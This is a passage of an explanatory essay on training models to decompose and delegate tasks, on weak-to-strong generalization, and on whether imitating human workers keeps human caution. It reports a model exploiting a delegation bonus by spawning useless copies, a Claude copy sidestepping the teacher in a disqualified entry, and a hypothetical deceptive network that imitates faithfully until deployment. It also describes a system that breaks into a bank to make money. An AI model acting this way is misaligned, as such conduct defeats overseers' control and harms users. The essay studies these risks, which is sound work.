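If one of four attempts is correct and earns 1 while the others earn 0, the correct attempt gets about +1.73 and the others about −0.58 each. If all four fail, none is better than the average, so the model learns nothing. If the model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, only 0.4% of groups of four will include a success. The method therefore works best on problems the model can already solve sometimes.

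It also needs answers that a program can check. Many questions in mathematics and programming have such answers, but the choice between two transit systems does not. Someone still has to judge the answer to a question like that, or the steps that led to it. Ought and Christiano had this kind of question in mind from the start.

### Models that delegate to copies of themselves

The same kind of training can teach a model to split up work. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *General learned delegation by clones*, gave a small language model a tool for starting copies of itself. Each copy gets its own subtask and context, much like a worker in a question tree, and returns a short result. The model was trained on arithmetic expressions with up to ten operations. Training rewarded correct final answers, with a deduction for excessive length, and included no demonstrations of how to delegate.

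The trained model solved more problems than the original model and averaged 930 tokens per problem, compared with 1,924 for the original. The same model trained with the same rewards but without copies averaged 1,455.

A recorded trace shows a suitable action in every context, but a reward for the final answer covers all the steps at once, which made it difficult to reward each step fairly. If the model combined its copies' results wrongly, even a copy that had done its sum correctly was penalised. Li and colleagues found that training became stable once they ignored copies that returned no readable answer. They also tried rewarding only the copies whose results appeared in the model's final reasoning, but this worked badly because the model sometimes arrived at the same figure by itself.

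Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Agent Optimization*, dealt with the problem by scoring every copy on its own subtask. The copies could start further copies, which produced trees several levels deep. Each copy's reward was

s + λ × (average of s over its direct subtasks)

Here s is a score from 0 to 1 for how well a copy did its task, and λ sets the size of a bonus for delegating well. With λ at 0.4, a copy that solves its task and has two of its three subtasks solved earns 1 + 0.4 × 2/3, or about 1.27. The table compares models trained to delegate with models trained to work alone.

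| Test | Alone | With copies |
|---|---|---|
| Crafting game, all levels | 73% | 96% |
| Crafting game, hardest level | 20% | 88% |
| Questions about very long transcripts (score out of 100) | 20.3 | 32.0 |
| Research questions on the web | 24% | 40% |

The models had practised the crafting game only at medium difficulty, but those that could delegate applied what they had learned to much larger trees. The gain on research questions comes from a test of only 50, and the delegating model took 18 times as long on those that both models solved. In most of these tests, the subtasks were smaller versions of the original task, whereas deciding how to compare two transit systems requires subtasks of quite different kinds.

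In the crafting game, a model reached 89% when its copies were scored on their own subtasks, compared with 79% when every copy received the score of the original task. A program could check each subtask in that game. In the other two tests, another language model judged the subtasks, a job that Ought's participants had done by hand.

The bonus failed in one version, where Gandhi and colleagues multiplied λ by the number of solved subtasks instead of the average across subtasks. Ten trivial subtasks were then worth 4 points, four times as much as solving the task itself. The model started more and more unnecessary copies, and after 40 training steps its success rate collapsed. With the average, the bonus can never exceed 0.4, regardless of the number of copies. A model trained on recorded workers would have been unlikely to learn to add unnecessary subtasks, because the workers gained nothing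 by doing so.

Moonshot, another Chinese company, trained only the part of its system that splits up the work. According to Kimi, its AI service, the K2.5 model directs up to 100 copies through as many as 1,500 steps. The copies did not change during training. *From Delegation to Coordination*, a paper from November 2026, points out that if a developer later uses the improved model in both roles, that model has to direct helpers that behave differently from those it trained with. The paper therefore trains both roles together. In the 2018 scheme, H' had to keep learning for much the same reason, because X's answers changed as X improved.

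*Reinforcement Learning with Decomposed Subtasks* (Terzolo, Sinha and Sacha, 2026) divides the reward more finely, splitting it among a fixed list of subtasks and giving more credit to the steps that seemed to have decided the outcome. This raised scores by 11.5 points on ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science tasks, and by 9.8 on a puzzle about crossing a frozen lake. It made no clear difference on HotpotQA or on a test of longer research, where there was less variation between subtasks to exploit.

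Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents*, trained a single model to split up tasks, solve the parts and write the criteria for judging them. They attribute most of the improvement to training the model to write criteria, which also made it better at solving subtasks. This is close to factored evaluation without people. It saves human workers' time, but we don't know whether they would have chosen the same criteria.

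### What demonstrations are still good for

A model can't learn from rewards for good delegation if it hardly ever delegates. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) reports that models generally made poor use of a system that let them divide long texts among helpers. Reinforcement learning with a modest amount of computing power explored too little to fix this, so the researchers used supervised examples to teach a way of splitting the texts. *Parallel-R1* (2025) similarly taught a model the format for following several lines of reasoning at once before rewarding it for using them well. In Wang, Sabanis and colleagues' experiment with financial questions, reinforcement learning achieved almost nothing until the model had learned from the experts' conversations.

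The systems that learned to delegate without demonstrations don't contradict this. Gandhi and colleagues note that their original model could already solve a few crafting tasks by delegating, so there were successes to reward from the beginning. For the long transcripts, they used the delegation bonus to get training started. So whether a designer needs examples depends on how often the model already splits a task sensibly.

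The examples do not have to come from people. The case for human demonstrations is stronger when the designer cares how the work is done, because a reward for correct answers does not keep the steps readable. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to follow and mixed several languages. To fix this, DeepSeek alternated supervised learning and reinforcement learning in the finished R1, and added a reward for sticking to one language. One of the supervised stages used about 800,000 examples, including the best of the model's own answers, so here too a model wrote much of the material that people would otherwise have had to supply.

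A model that starts from human demonstrations may not keep writing steps the way people did. In the financial experiment, the model produced far fewer subquestions after reinforcement learning than it had learned to produce from the experts, so a person checking the work would have less to read. In Gandhi and colleagues' system, the copies can also return data in any form that suits the copy above them, not necessarily as sentences.

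A designer who wants steps that people can follow and would endorse has to reward those qualities directly. A reward model trained on people's judgments of steps could then score millions more steps, but it would also reproduce any mistakes the judges made consistently.

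## Whether imitated workers keep human limits of skill

A worker in a question tree makes mistakes, has limited knowledge, sees only a small piece of the question and has perhaps 15 minutes to work on it. A model trained on recordings of such workers may take on some of these limits and lose others, including the limit of seeing only a small piece of the question, which Ought wanted to keep.

### Mistakes that differ and mistakes that workers share

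Suppose three workers answer the same yes-or-no subquestion, and each is right 70% of the time, independently of the others. The probability that all three are right is 0.7³, or 34.3%, and the probability that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or 44.1%. The majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time, although no single worker does better than 70%. With five workers, the majority would be right 83.7% of the time.

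A worker model can get the same benefit without a vote if it favours the most likely answer, because it learns from many people who acted in similar contexts. Behaviour cloning teaches it to give the right answer a probability of 0.7, so if it draws at random from its probabilities, it is right 70% of the time, like the workers. Developers can make it favour the most likely answer by lowering a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 1, the model uses the probabilities as it learned them. At 0.5, the software squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to 1, which turns 0.7 and 0.3 into 0.84 and 0.16. Near zero, the model picks the most likely answer almost every time.

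Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested this with chess in *Transcendence*. They trained small language models on lists of moves from games on the website Lichess, without giving them the board or the rules. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. At a temperature near zero, the first two played at a rating of about 1500, well above anyone they had learned from. At a temperature of 1, they did not have this advantage. Zhang and colleagues also proved that, at a temperature of 1, a model that perfectly reproduces the mixture of its sources can't beat the best of them if all the sources face the same situations equally often.

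Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions. Weak players often play reasonably until they blunder at a critical moment, but they blunder in different ways, so the sound move is still the most common one. Lowering the first model's temperature from 1 to nearly zero raised the share of its moves that matched a strong chess program's top choice from 22.6% to 29.6%.

The third model did not surpass its sources. Zhang and colleagues suspect that a player rated 1000 is roughly a player rated 1500 who makes random errors, but that the same is not true of players rated 1500 and 2000. They found that the stronger groups' moves varied less, which fits this explanation. They also stress that their result is about removing errors and is not evidence that a model can find solutions no human expert could.

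The same condition applies to question trees. If a developer hires careful workers and trains them all in one method, they make fewer random slips for the model to average away. The remaining mistakes are more likely to come from the method and so to be shared by every worker.

Shared mistakes limit how much adding workers can improve accuracy. Suppose that all three workers have the same misconception about one question in five, and that each is still right 70% of the time overall. The majority is then right 76.6% of the time, and a thousand more workers who share the misconception could not raise that above 80%. Comparing the workers' answers doesn't reveal the shared mistakes either. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) shows for a simple class of models that disagreements between supervisors contain no information about an error they all share. To find such an error, a developer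 would have to include some subquestions whose correct answers are already known.

Li and Cai also show that a student model inherits only the errors it can represent. In one of their examples, two sets of supervisors have the same average squared error of 5, but the student's error is 3 with one set and 6 with the other. This limit probably helps little with human workers, because a language model trained on an enormous amount of human writing can represent most of the mistakes people make.

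### What the workers know between them

Workers also differ in what they know. In *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, Cunningham (2023) points out that people tend to write about subjects they know. A model that predicts the typical answer will therefore answer questions about water like a hydrologist and about insects like an entomologist, but also about astrology like an astrologer.

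Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* with simulated experts and a large collection of invented facts. In the first experiment, 100 experts each knew only 20% of the facts and made independent errors. A model trained on their writing got more than 80% right, because wrong answers were scattered and the right one was still the most common. In the second experiment, each expert knew as little as 1% of the facts but wrote mostly about those. With enough experts, the model's accuracy was nearly perfect.

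For two experts, a and b, and a model that reproduces their mixture, the model can beat both of them only if the following average over all questions x is positive:

(r(a, x) − r(b, x)) × (g(a, x) − g(b, x))

Here r is how well an expert does on a question, and g is that expert's share of the training data on that question. Whoever is better at a question also has to answer it more often.

This is a problem for question trees, because workers don't choose their questions. In Mosaic, a scheduler assigned the workspaces. If the scheduler gives every worker an equal share of every kind of question, the second factor is always zero, and the model gains nothing from the workers' specialities. The model can still average away random errors, but if one worker in ten understands insurance and the other nine share a misunderstanding, it learns the misunderstanding. Cunningham has a similar concern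 about training language models on answers by paid raters who are not experts. Sending questions to workers who know the subject would fix this, but it requires a more complicated scheduler and more expensive workers.

Some questions require facts that no single worker knows. Abreu and colleagues trained a model on experts in separate areas and tested it on questions that each combined facts from two areas. It answered 34% correctly, compared with 20% for a simple guessing rule. When the model wrote down the intermediate fact first, it answered more than 60% correctly. A question tree always includes the intermediate answers, so it should be better at combining workers' knowledge than a distilled model that answers in one pass.

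### When the student knows more than its supervisor

In the 2018 experiments, H' started with no knowledge, but a language model has usually read far more than any worker. Training it to copy a worker might make it answer as if it knew only what the worker knows.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this at OpenAI with small models in the role of people. They fine-tuned a small model on true answers, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a much stronger model on those labels. For comparison, they also trained the strong model on true answers. Their measure is the performance gap recovered:

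(student − supervisor) / (strong model trained on true answers − supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75%, and the strong model trained on true answers 90%, the student has recovered half the gap between the other two. A student that only copies its supervisor recovers none of it.

The students nearly always did better than their supervisors. On 22 language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half the gap. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost none of it with the smallest supervisors but over 40% when student and supervisor were close in size. Results were worst for judging which of two chatbot replies people would prefer, where students usually recovered about 10%. This task is the most like factored evaluation, in which workers compare two answers.

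Students copied some of their supervisors' errors, though larger students copied fewer. When the supervisor was much weaker, the student's accuracy often rose early in training and then fell before the end of the first pass through the labels. With unlimited data, Burns and colleagues would expect the student to imitate its supervisor perfectly and perform no better. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) cites a large study of language models in which the student's advantage over its teacher eventually collapsed as teacher-labelled examples were added. Training on more traces can therefore make a worker model imitate people more closely while doing the work less well.

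One remedy was to reward the student for being confident in its own predictions, even where they contradicted the supervisor. When the gap between the two models was largest, this raised the median share recovered on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. The reward also makes the student a less faithful copy, which matters if the designer chose the workers for how they reason.

Burns and colleagues warned that human supervisors may be harder to surpass than the small language models that acted as supervisors in their experiments. The strong models had probably never learned how a small model makes mistakes, so those mistakes were hard to imitate. A future model would know a great deal about human behaviour and could easily learn to predict what a person would say, including the errors. Worker models are an extreme case because behaviour cloning trains them to predict what a person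 would do.

Cunningham gives an example of how this could hide knowledge. A model trained on astronomical records might learn a pattern that no astronomer had noticed. It may use the pattern if it has to complete the sentence "On June the 16th Venus was observed to be". But if someone asks it where Venus will be on 16 June, which is the kind of prompt a worker model always gets, it may ignore the pattern and answer as an astronomer would.

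### Better results with weak supervisors

Later work has recovered much more of the gap, often by copying selectively. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small network to estimate from a weak teacher's internal activations whether each of the teacher's answers was right. They trained it on one set of questions with known answers, then used it to rate the teacher's answers to other questions of the same format. The student trained only on the highest-rated answers. The table shows average accuracy on five sets of multiple-choice questions.

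| Student | Teacher's accuracy | Student before training | Trained on random teacher answers | Trained on trusted answers | Trained on true answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2, 7 billion parameters | 43.1% | 65.1% | 69.3% | 73.7% | 73.8% |
| OLMo2, 13 billion | 43.1% | 73.8% | 74.7% | 80.9% | 81.2% |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 52.6% | 79.4% | 86.0% | 87.1% | 87.0% |

Training on trusted answers worked about as well as training on true ones. The method worked less well when the network had to rate answers in a format it hadn't learned on, such as chess moves after training on multiple-choice questions. It also can't be used directly on human workers, because nobody can read a worker's internal activations. A developer would have to decide which steps to keep by judging the trace or by checking whether workers agree.

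In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), two researchers spent seven days adjusting four existing methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap between two small Qwen models on judging chatbot replies. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then searched for better methods for five days, at a cost of about $18,000, and reached 0.97. The copies could submit unlimited attempts for scoring, so the results on two other tasks are more informative. The best method recovered 0.94 of the gap on checking mathematics and 0.47 on checking code.

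*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, explains how several of the methods worked. One, which recovered 0.78 on chatbot replies, used the strong model's own predictions and the teacher's confidence to estimate how likely each label was to be wrong. It corrected the labels using these estimates, retrained the student and repeated the process. When the researchers tried this on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production system, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise.

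Much of the methods' effectiveness comes from what the student already knows. In one disqualified entry, a copy of Claude left out the teacher and had the strong model choose the most common answer to each mathematics problem, which was usually right. A student can thus overcome gaps in its supervisor's knowledge by relying less on the supervisor. A worker model that did this would abandon some of the reasoning that people had recorded and endorsed.

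### A worker who has already read the book

Ought's workers see only what someone passes to them, but a pretrained model also has its training knowledge in every workspace. Suppose a worker gets one page of *Pride and Prejudice* and is asked why a character refuses an invitation. A person who has never read the novel has to work from that page. A large language model has probably learned from the novel and from many essays about it, so it can answer from the rest of the plot even if its context contains only that page.

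People also use outside knowledge, like the worker who supplied the figure of 60 litres for a shower. But a designer can pick workers who have never read a particular novel, and even a well-read person has only a small part of the knowledge stored in a language model.

Behaviour cloning does little to prevent a model from using knowledge that the workers lacked, because any knowledge that helps it predict the recorded action lowers the loss, whatever its source. If the records contain many cases in which workers replied that the page didn't contain the answer, the model can learn to do the same. But it then has to learn what a worker would not have known, which is harder than learning to use the page.

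The extra knowledge often improves the answer. In the project on summarising novels, the model that mistook an invitation to dance for a marriage proposal could have avoided the error by remembering the plot. But that success can be misleading when used to predict how the tree will do on a company's private files, which nobody has written essays about. There the model has only the text it is given, and may make the same kind of mistake.

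The trace also becomes less useful for inspection. It may show a worker model receiving three sentences and giving a correct answer that does not follow from them. A reader who checks each step against its context can see that something is missing but not where the answer came from. If the model's stored version of the plot is wrong, voting among copies won't help, since they will probably all make the same mistake.

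A developer can test a worker model by giving it material it can't have seen before. Abreu and colleagues replaced the people and places in their collection of facts with invented names, so the model couldn't answer from what it had learned earlier. A developer could also replace the names in a novel, though a model might still recognise a famous plot. Newly written texts are safer but take more work to produce. With either kind of text, a large drop in accuracy would show that the tree had relied heavily on knowledge that wasn't passed down it.

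### Fifteen minutes at machine speed

A model can do 15 minutes of a worker's work in less time. *Just Imitate Humans?*, a post on an online forum, gives two reasons for optimism about imitating people: the imitations could run much faster than human thought, and there could be very many of them. The post suggests recording a group of people in a house as they respond at a keyboard to pictures, films and sounds, and then training a model to act as the group does.

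In the thought experiment with 100 assistants per worker, a tree with three levels of assistants takes people about 250,000 hours. If a model did each worker's 15 minutes of work in ten seconds, the same tree would take about 2,800 hours of machine time. A thousand copies running in parallel could finish it in roughly three hours, plus any time waiting for answers from lower levels.

The model can work faster than the people it imitates, but it still copies the amount of thought they put into each step. A model trained on the rushed work from Mosaic would not become more careful with more time, because it has no examples of these workers taking their time. The designer can let the model ask more subquestions only if the records show workers doing so when they have a larger budget.

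A tree of human-level workers can answer a question that none of them could answer alone if the question splits into parts that each fit into one short step and the workers can combine the answers correctly. Ought's experiments with people did not establish that open-ended questions split this way. If they don't, more or faster copies of the workers won't make up for the short steps.

### When the model is better than the worker

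In 2022, Ought's staff thought language models were barely good enough to stand in for crowdworkers. Leading models now do many of the small steps in a question tree, such as checking a calculation or finding a fact in a long document, better than a typical crowdworker. Training such a model to copy typical workers may therefore make it worse. DeepSeek argues only that human-written examples keep a model from exceeding their level.

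The most direct evidence comes from *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025). In one task, a model saw two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and had to identify the man's. Five people doing the same task were right 60% of the time on the test examples. A model that learned from labels it had produced itself reached 80%, the same as with true labels. It did significantly worse when the researchers instead gave it the human labels as examples. Only 54% of those labels were right, barely better than chance.

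To produce its own labels, the model starts with a few random ones and keeps adding and revising them. The method looks for the set of labels with the highest value of

α × (how well the model can predict each label from the others) − (number of contradictions)

where α sets the balance between the two terms. A contradiction would be, for example, labelling post A as the man's when it is shown first and post B as the man's when the order is reversed. People supply the questions and the rule about contradictions, but no answers.

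The blog task is unusual, because people have little practice at it, and the human test score comes from only 100 examples. But the model's own labels also beat crowdworkers' labels on which of two chatbot replies was more helpful and harmless, a task much closer to a worker's job. In a larger test, the researchers trained two assistants based on Claude 4 Sonnet, one with rewards learned from Anthropic's human labels and the other from labels the model had produced. The two did about equally well on average, though the one trained without human labels scored higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and coding.

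Copying a weaker source doesn't always harm a model. In experiments by Uzunoğlu and colleagues, the largest OLMo2 student had an accuracy of 73.8% before training and gained about one percentage point from copying random answers by a teacher with an accuracy of 43.1%. This is probably because brief fine-tuning mainly taught it the format of the task. But according to *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026), direct copying holds a strong model to a less capable way of acting and damages its existing general ability. Park, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation*, similarly warn that a weak teacher's limits may become the student's limits.

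One alternative is to copy what a weaker source has learned instead of how it behaves. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) compares a small model before and after reinforcement learning. A stronger model then receives this reward for taking action a in context c:

log(probability of a after training / probability of a before training)

If training doubled the small model's probability of checking a result, the stronger model gets a reward of log 2, or about 0.69, for checking, even if the small model still rarely does it. Rewarding the stronger model this way raised its accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 48.3% to 58.3%. A rough equivalent with people would be to record workers before and after they learn a method of reasoning and reward the model for the steps that became more common.

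Unlike typical workers, experts can still solve some problems that leading models cannot. Mendes, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation*, found that training models to imitate experts' written solutions directly doesn't work, because experts leave out steps that a human reader can fill in. They instead had the models expand the solutions into detailed reasoning, then trained them to concentrate on the experts' insights. With fewer than 1,000 solutions, this raised the share of problems solved at least once in 128 attempts by up to 31%.

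There is less evidence about choosing subquestions, the part of the job that most interested Ought. Crowdworkers wrote correct decompositions 97.4% of the time in BREAK, and a strong open model wrote valid ones 86% of the time. The two figures come from different questions and standards, but they give no reason to think the crowdworkers were worse.

People may also want something that a model can't work out from its own knowledge. Wen and colleagues demonstrated this with pairs of poems, defining the better poem in each pair as the one that mentioned the sun. Their method did no better than chance, because nothing the model had learned about good poems favored mentioning the sun. A new way of splitting up questions could be equally hard for a model to infer. A designer who wanted it would then have to show the model examples, even if the model was already more skilled than the people who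 wrote them.

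## Whether imitation preserves human caution and values

Human traces may be worth training on for the caution they show, even if the worker model is more skilled than the people it copies. Stuhlmüller's case for safety relied on this caution, since any bad outcome would have to result from steps that careful people endorsed.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI and a critic of iterated amplification, thought exact imitation would avoid a problem that reinforcement learning creates. In his example, a developer rewards a system for writing programs that solve a Rubik's cube. Running a program shows whether it solves the cube, but not whether it also makes the computer's memory give off mobile phone signals. An exact copy of a human programmer would write only what the programmer would have written, so it would have no hidden purpose if the programmer had none. But Yudkowsky doubted that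 anyone could make the copies exact enough, or that a large tree of copies would be as safe as a single one.

### Careful workers in a careless tree

*Paul's research agenda FAQ* (2018), which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, describes how a tree of well-meaning assistants can go wrong. In its example, an operator wants to increase YouTube's revenue. One group of assistants suggests aiming for more views, and another group raises the figure by counting every view three times. The second group doesn't know what the figure is for, so it has no reason to object.

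The fault can also lie in how a worker splits a single question. Saunders (2018), in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, considers a worker who has to find out what action the user wants. The worker asks what the user's values are, and then which action is best according to those values. Both subquestions sound sensible, but the first answer can only be an approximation. Whoever gets the second question will look for the action that scores highest under that approximation, which may score well only because the approximation is wrong. Christiano suggested asking what to do given that the first answer is a best guess about the user's values. A worker can then reply that it would be better to check with the user.

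Yudkowsky compared the tree to the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment in which a person who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following written rules. The system as a whole may understand Chinese, but the person doesn't, and couldn't use the system to order the food they like. Yudkowsky asked how workers who start out knowing only arithmetic, and who leave after a day, could invent an advanced method of training neural networks that depends on calculus. If they did it by following rules they didn't understand, none of them could tell whether the tree was using the method for good or ill, and their good intentions would make no difference.

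Christiano replied that he had never claimed that a system of safe parts is safe. In his view, the danger comes from particular kinds of optimisation, such as a search for whatever scores highest on a flawed measure. He planned to start with weak agents that don't optimise in these ways, combine them in a way that adds ability but not dangerous optimisation, and repeat. He agreed that well-meaning workers could together carry out a dangerous search. He thought the real disagreement was about how far people can divide up intellectual work, and he wanted to settle it with experiments on simple tasks.

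If Christiano is right, safety depends less on the workers' characters than on how they split questions. A split like the one Saunders describes would be hard to filter out of the traces because it looks like good practice.

### How inexact a copy can be

Yudkowsky's other doubt was about copies that are nearly right. A slightly less clever copy of a trustworthy programmer would still not hide phone signals in a program, but a copy that people merely can't tell from the original could do anything that people can't detect. So it matters which of these kinds of similarity the training produces.

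Behaviour cloning lowers the average loss, which rare departures from human behaviour barely change. Suppose a worker model matches the human workers exactly, except that one time in a million it does something none of them would do. Its average loss rises by only about 0.000001. In the tree with three levels of assistants, which has just over a million workers, the chance of at least one such action is about 64%, even if each worker acts only once. People would have to check a million steps on average to find one, which would take more than eight years of full-time work at a minute a step.

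Most random errors would do little harm. Yudkowsky was more worried about a model deliberately choosing where to make errors. Exact imitation is harder than doing the task, so he expected a model that could imitate people exactly to be at least as capable as they were, and probably more so. Developers would then have to trust a very powerful system in order to build the one that was supposed to be safe.

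In 2018, Christiano accepted most of this. He did not think perfect imitation was plausible and did not rely on it. He hoped that a more capable overseer with some access to the model's reasoning could recognise harmful side effects, and that other methods could find the situations in which the model was most likely to behave badly. The copies could then make many mistakes without working towards a harmful aim. If someone showed him that either the oversight or the search for these situations was impossible, he said, he would largely give up hope for the approach. According to the *FAQ*, imitation mainly gets each new model started, and most of the assurance comes from rewards and from questioning the model about its reasoning.

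### When only a few workers are cautious

Lowering a worker model's sampling temperature to remove blunders can also remove caution. Suppose one in ten workers who see a risky plan asks whether the user has approved it, and the rest carry on. If 20 workers see parts of the plan, the chance that at least one asks is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. A worker model at a temperature of 1 would give the same protection if its choices were independent. At a temperature near zero, it would always take the most common action, which is to carry on without asking.

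The designer could avoid this by agreeing with the workers beforehand on which plans they should ask about. Asking would then be the usual action in those contexts, and a lower temperature would make the model ask more reliably. But this works only for dangers that someone has anticipated.

Wei Dai raised the more basic problem that people themselves may not be safe in extreme or unusual circumstances, in which case an exact copy would be unsafe too. In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano similarly imagined that he might feel an irresistible urge to watch the world burn on one day in a million. If three copies of him had such days independently and decided by majority vote, the group would act on the urge about once in 330 billion days.

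Voting doesn't help if all the copies see something that would corrupt any of them. An argument that persuades one copy of Christiano to sabotage the work will persuade the others too. Christiano called this kind of situation an attack. Saunders gives blackmail and misleading philosophical arguments as possible examples, and notes that a corrupted worker can pass the attack on to others. A larger tree also has more workers who might come across an attack by chance.

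### A planner without the human limits

*Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (Krueger, 2019) describes how imitation might produce a harmful aim that nobody demonstrated. People's decisions come partly from planning, so a flexible model that copies those decisions well will probably learn to plan, though probably not in exactly the same way. For example, a person may plan only a certain distance ahead, while the model learns to plan without that limit. Such a model could start to seek resources or influence, because these help with almost any goal.

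How people record traces could affect how likely imitation is to preserve human caution and values. For example, a model can learn that a worker's time limit is part of the job only if the recorded contexts include that limit.

Krueger was unsure how much the problem mattered. An approximate copy might be good enough, and designers could choose types of model that can't easily learn to plan.

### The case that imitation is safe

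Cohen and Hutter (2025) give the most detailed defence in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. They consider only whether an advanced imitator of humans would take control of humanity and then cause or allow its extinction. They argue that no human has ever gained such control, and very few would accept extinction if they had it. An advanced imitator should imitate people well, but a model that did both of these things would be a very poor imitation and easy to spot. They conclude that anyone who predicts this outcome needs to justify every step very carefully.

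One reader objected that nobody has ever had the chance to rule the world, so there is no record of what people would do if they had it. Another replied that there would probably be many imitators, none of which would become all-powerful overnight. The objection weakens the claim that a human would never seize control, but it has less force against the claim that few people would want everyone dead.

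Cohen and Hutter use similar reasoning against Krueger. They argue that someone who planned without any limits would take over the world to be sure of succeeding, and nobody in the training data behaves like that. A model also has to account for all its data, and one that predicted ordinary human behaviour in most contexts but perfect planning in a few would be needlessly complicated. Krueger called an earlier version of this reply a very good argument, but he still thought that a neural network might learn to plan in a sudden leap and learn the human limits only later, leaving a dangerous period in between.

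### A part of the network that plays along

Another argument is that a model trained to imitate people could be deceptive. Evan Hubinger and colleagues made this argument about reinforcement learning in 2019, and others have applied it to imitation. Part of a network might develop its own aim and understand that it is being trained. Because training would change it if it predicted people badly, it would predict them faithfully until developers deployed the model, and only then pursue its aim. Until then, its output would look the same as an honest imitator's.

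Cohen and Hutter doubt that any part of an imitator would come to understand its situation in this way. Training keeps a part only if it improves the current prediction, and it can do that without beliefs about the computer it runs on or about what happens after the next adjustment to the network.

They also doubt that the deceptive part would survive training. Some other part of the network has to work out what a person would do, and the deceptive part only lets that prediction through, so training should gradually find a better use for its parameters (the numbers that determine how the network behaves). They compare this to a network that learns to identify both pictures and sounds, then gets worse at sounds if training continues with pictures alone.

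Cohen and Hutter say this objection casts grave doubt on the deception argument but does not refute it. The objection depends on how developers build the network, and it is harder to make if the same parameters do several jobs. Cohen and Hutter have more confidence in arguments that would hold for any design.

### The same model, called a million times

Cohen and Hutter do not discuss question trees, but their reasoning seems to apply well to a single call to a worker model. The model sees a short context, takes one action and keeps no memory of it, so a hidden part would have even less reason to think beyond the current prediction. It is less clear whether the reasoning applies if developers retrain the model on contexts that its own earlier actions helped create, as in DAgger, because its actions then affect what it learns later.

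Their main argument applies much less to the tree as a whole, because the tree does not imitate anyone, and nobody has ever spent 250,000 hours on one question. The fact that no human has taken control of humanity is good evidence about what a faithful copy would do in one workspace, but weak evidence about what a million copies might produce together. In the YouTube example, the tree goes wrong even though none of its parts has a hidden aim.

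Choosing among a model's suggestions moves a decomposition tree further from human behaviour. A commenter on *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* thought it was safe to pick a slightly lucky imitation of a human, but warned against doing so repeatedly. Suppose a developer has the model suggest ten actions at each of 20 steps and keeps the highest-scoring one each time. A person might well have taken any one of the chosen actions, but the chance that a person would happen to take a top-tenth action 20 times in a row is 1 in 10²⁰. The result may depend more on the scoring method than on the people the model imitated.

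The defence is also hard to extend to X, the distilled model in iterated amplification, because after a few rounds X learns answers that no person could have given alone. It doesn't cover models that developers go on to train with rewards either. Cohen and Hutter contrast imitators with systems trained to be as competent as possible over the long term, and they consider those systems a serious danger.

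Developers often try to combine the two by rewarding a model while penalising it for moving away from a trusted policy. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2025) that this safeguard can fail when the trusted policy is only a learned prediction. A good predictor does not rule out strange actions in situations it knows little about. If it gives one of them a probability of 1 in 1,000, a model that takes the action for certain incurs a penalty of about 6.9 (the natural log of 1,000) times the weight the developer chose. A large enough reward outweighs that. They propose that the imitator instead ask for help when uncertain, which is close to the abstention that Stuhlmüller wanted from worker models.

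### Imitating only a small part of what people do

Wei Dai replied to Krueger that Christiano's newer plans no longer involved imitating everything a person does. As Dai understood them, a model would copy only a small part of human behaviour, which it could hopefully learn exactly. Christiano had written that this would probably work if people could keep splitting questions until only very simple ones were left. He thought it more likely than not that the human part could shrink to small questions or disappear, if iterated amplification worked at all.

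Saunders explains how small the questions would have to be. Christiano guessed that a worker would probably be safe with 10⁸ possible contexts and probably unsafe with 10³⁰. The table shows roughly how much a worker could see at once in each case.

| Contents of the workspace | 10⁸ contexts | 10³⁰ contexts |
|---|---|---|
| Words from a vocabulary of 10,000 | 2 | 7 |
| Lowercase letters | 5 | 20 |
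| Pixels in 16 shades of grey | 6 | 24 |

Two words are too few to hold a clever argument or a threat. Workers could still handle long texts with pointers. Because there are so few possible contexts, a table listing the right action for each could replace the worker, much like the cache in Patchwork, and a developer could check a model against it. Filling in the whole table at a minute per entry would take one person about 840 years, so people would have to share the work or leave out the rarer contexts. Saunders concludes that anyone who doubts that a tree of such tables could do a task should also doubt that these workers could.

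This makes the system less capable. A good translator knows far more than they can explain, and uses that knowledge only when they see a whole sentence in context. Given two words at a time, they can do little more than a dictionary. The decomposition tree would have to recover the lost skill through explicit rules or outside sources such as human translators. Saunders says people would first have to work out how to reason explicitly, and the model would learn that instead of learning to reason from people.

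Christiano was more hopeful. He had played three rounds of a game in which two players disagreed about what was in a picture. Each supported their claims with simpler ones, such as that a cat's ear is bounded by two lines at a certain angle, until they disagreed about a single pixel, which the judge could check. He thought the honest player could win quite easily, which suggested that a tree could recognise pictures from tiny pieces. But three informal rounds are weak evidence, and recognising a cat is a much better-defined task than judging what a user would object to.

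Wei Dai feared that caution would be lost in the same way as the translator's skill. To be careful on a user's behalf, a worker has to picture what the user wants, notice when a request is ambiguous and weigh several concerns at once. Much of this relies on knowledge that people can't put into words. Workers who see only fragments might take every request literally. In Dai's example, a user asks for help making money, and the system breaks into a bank because it lacks the knowledge that the user would object.

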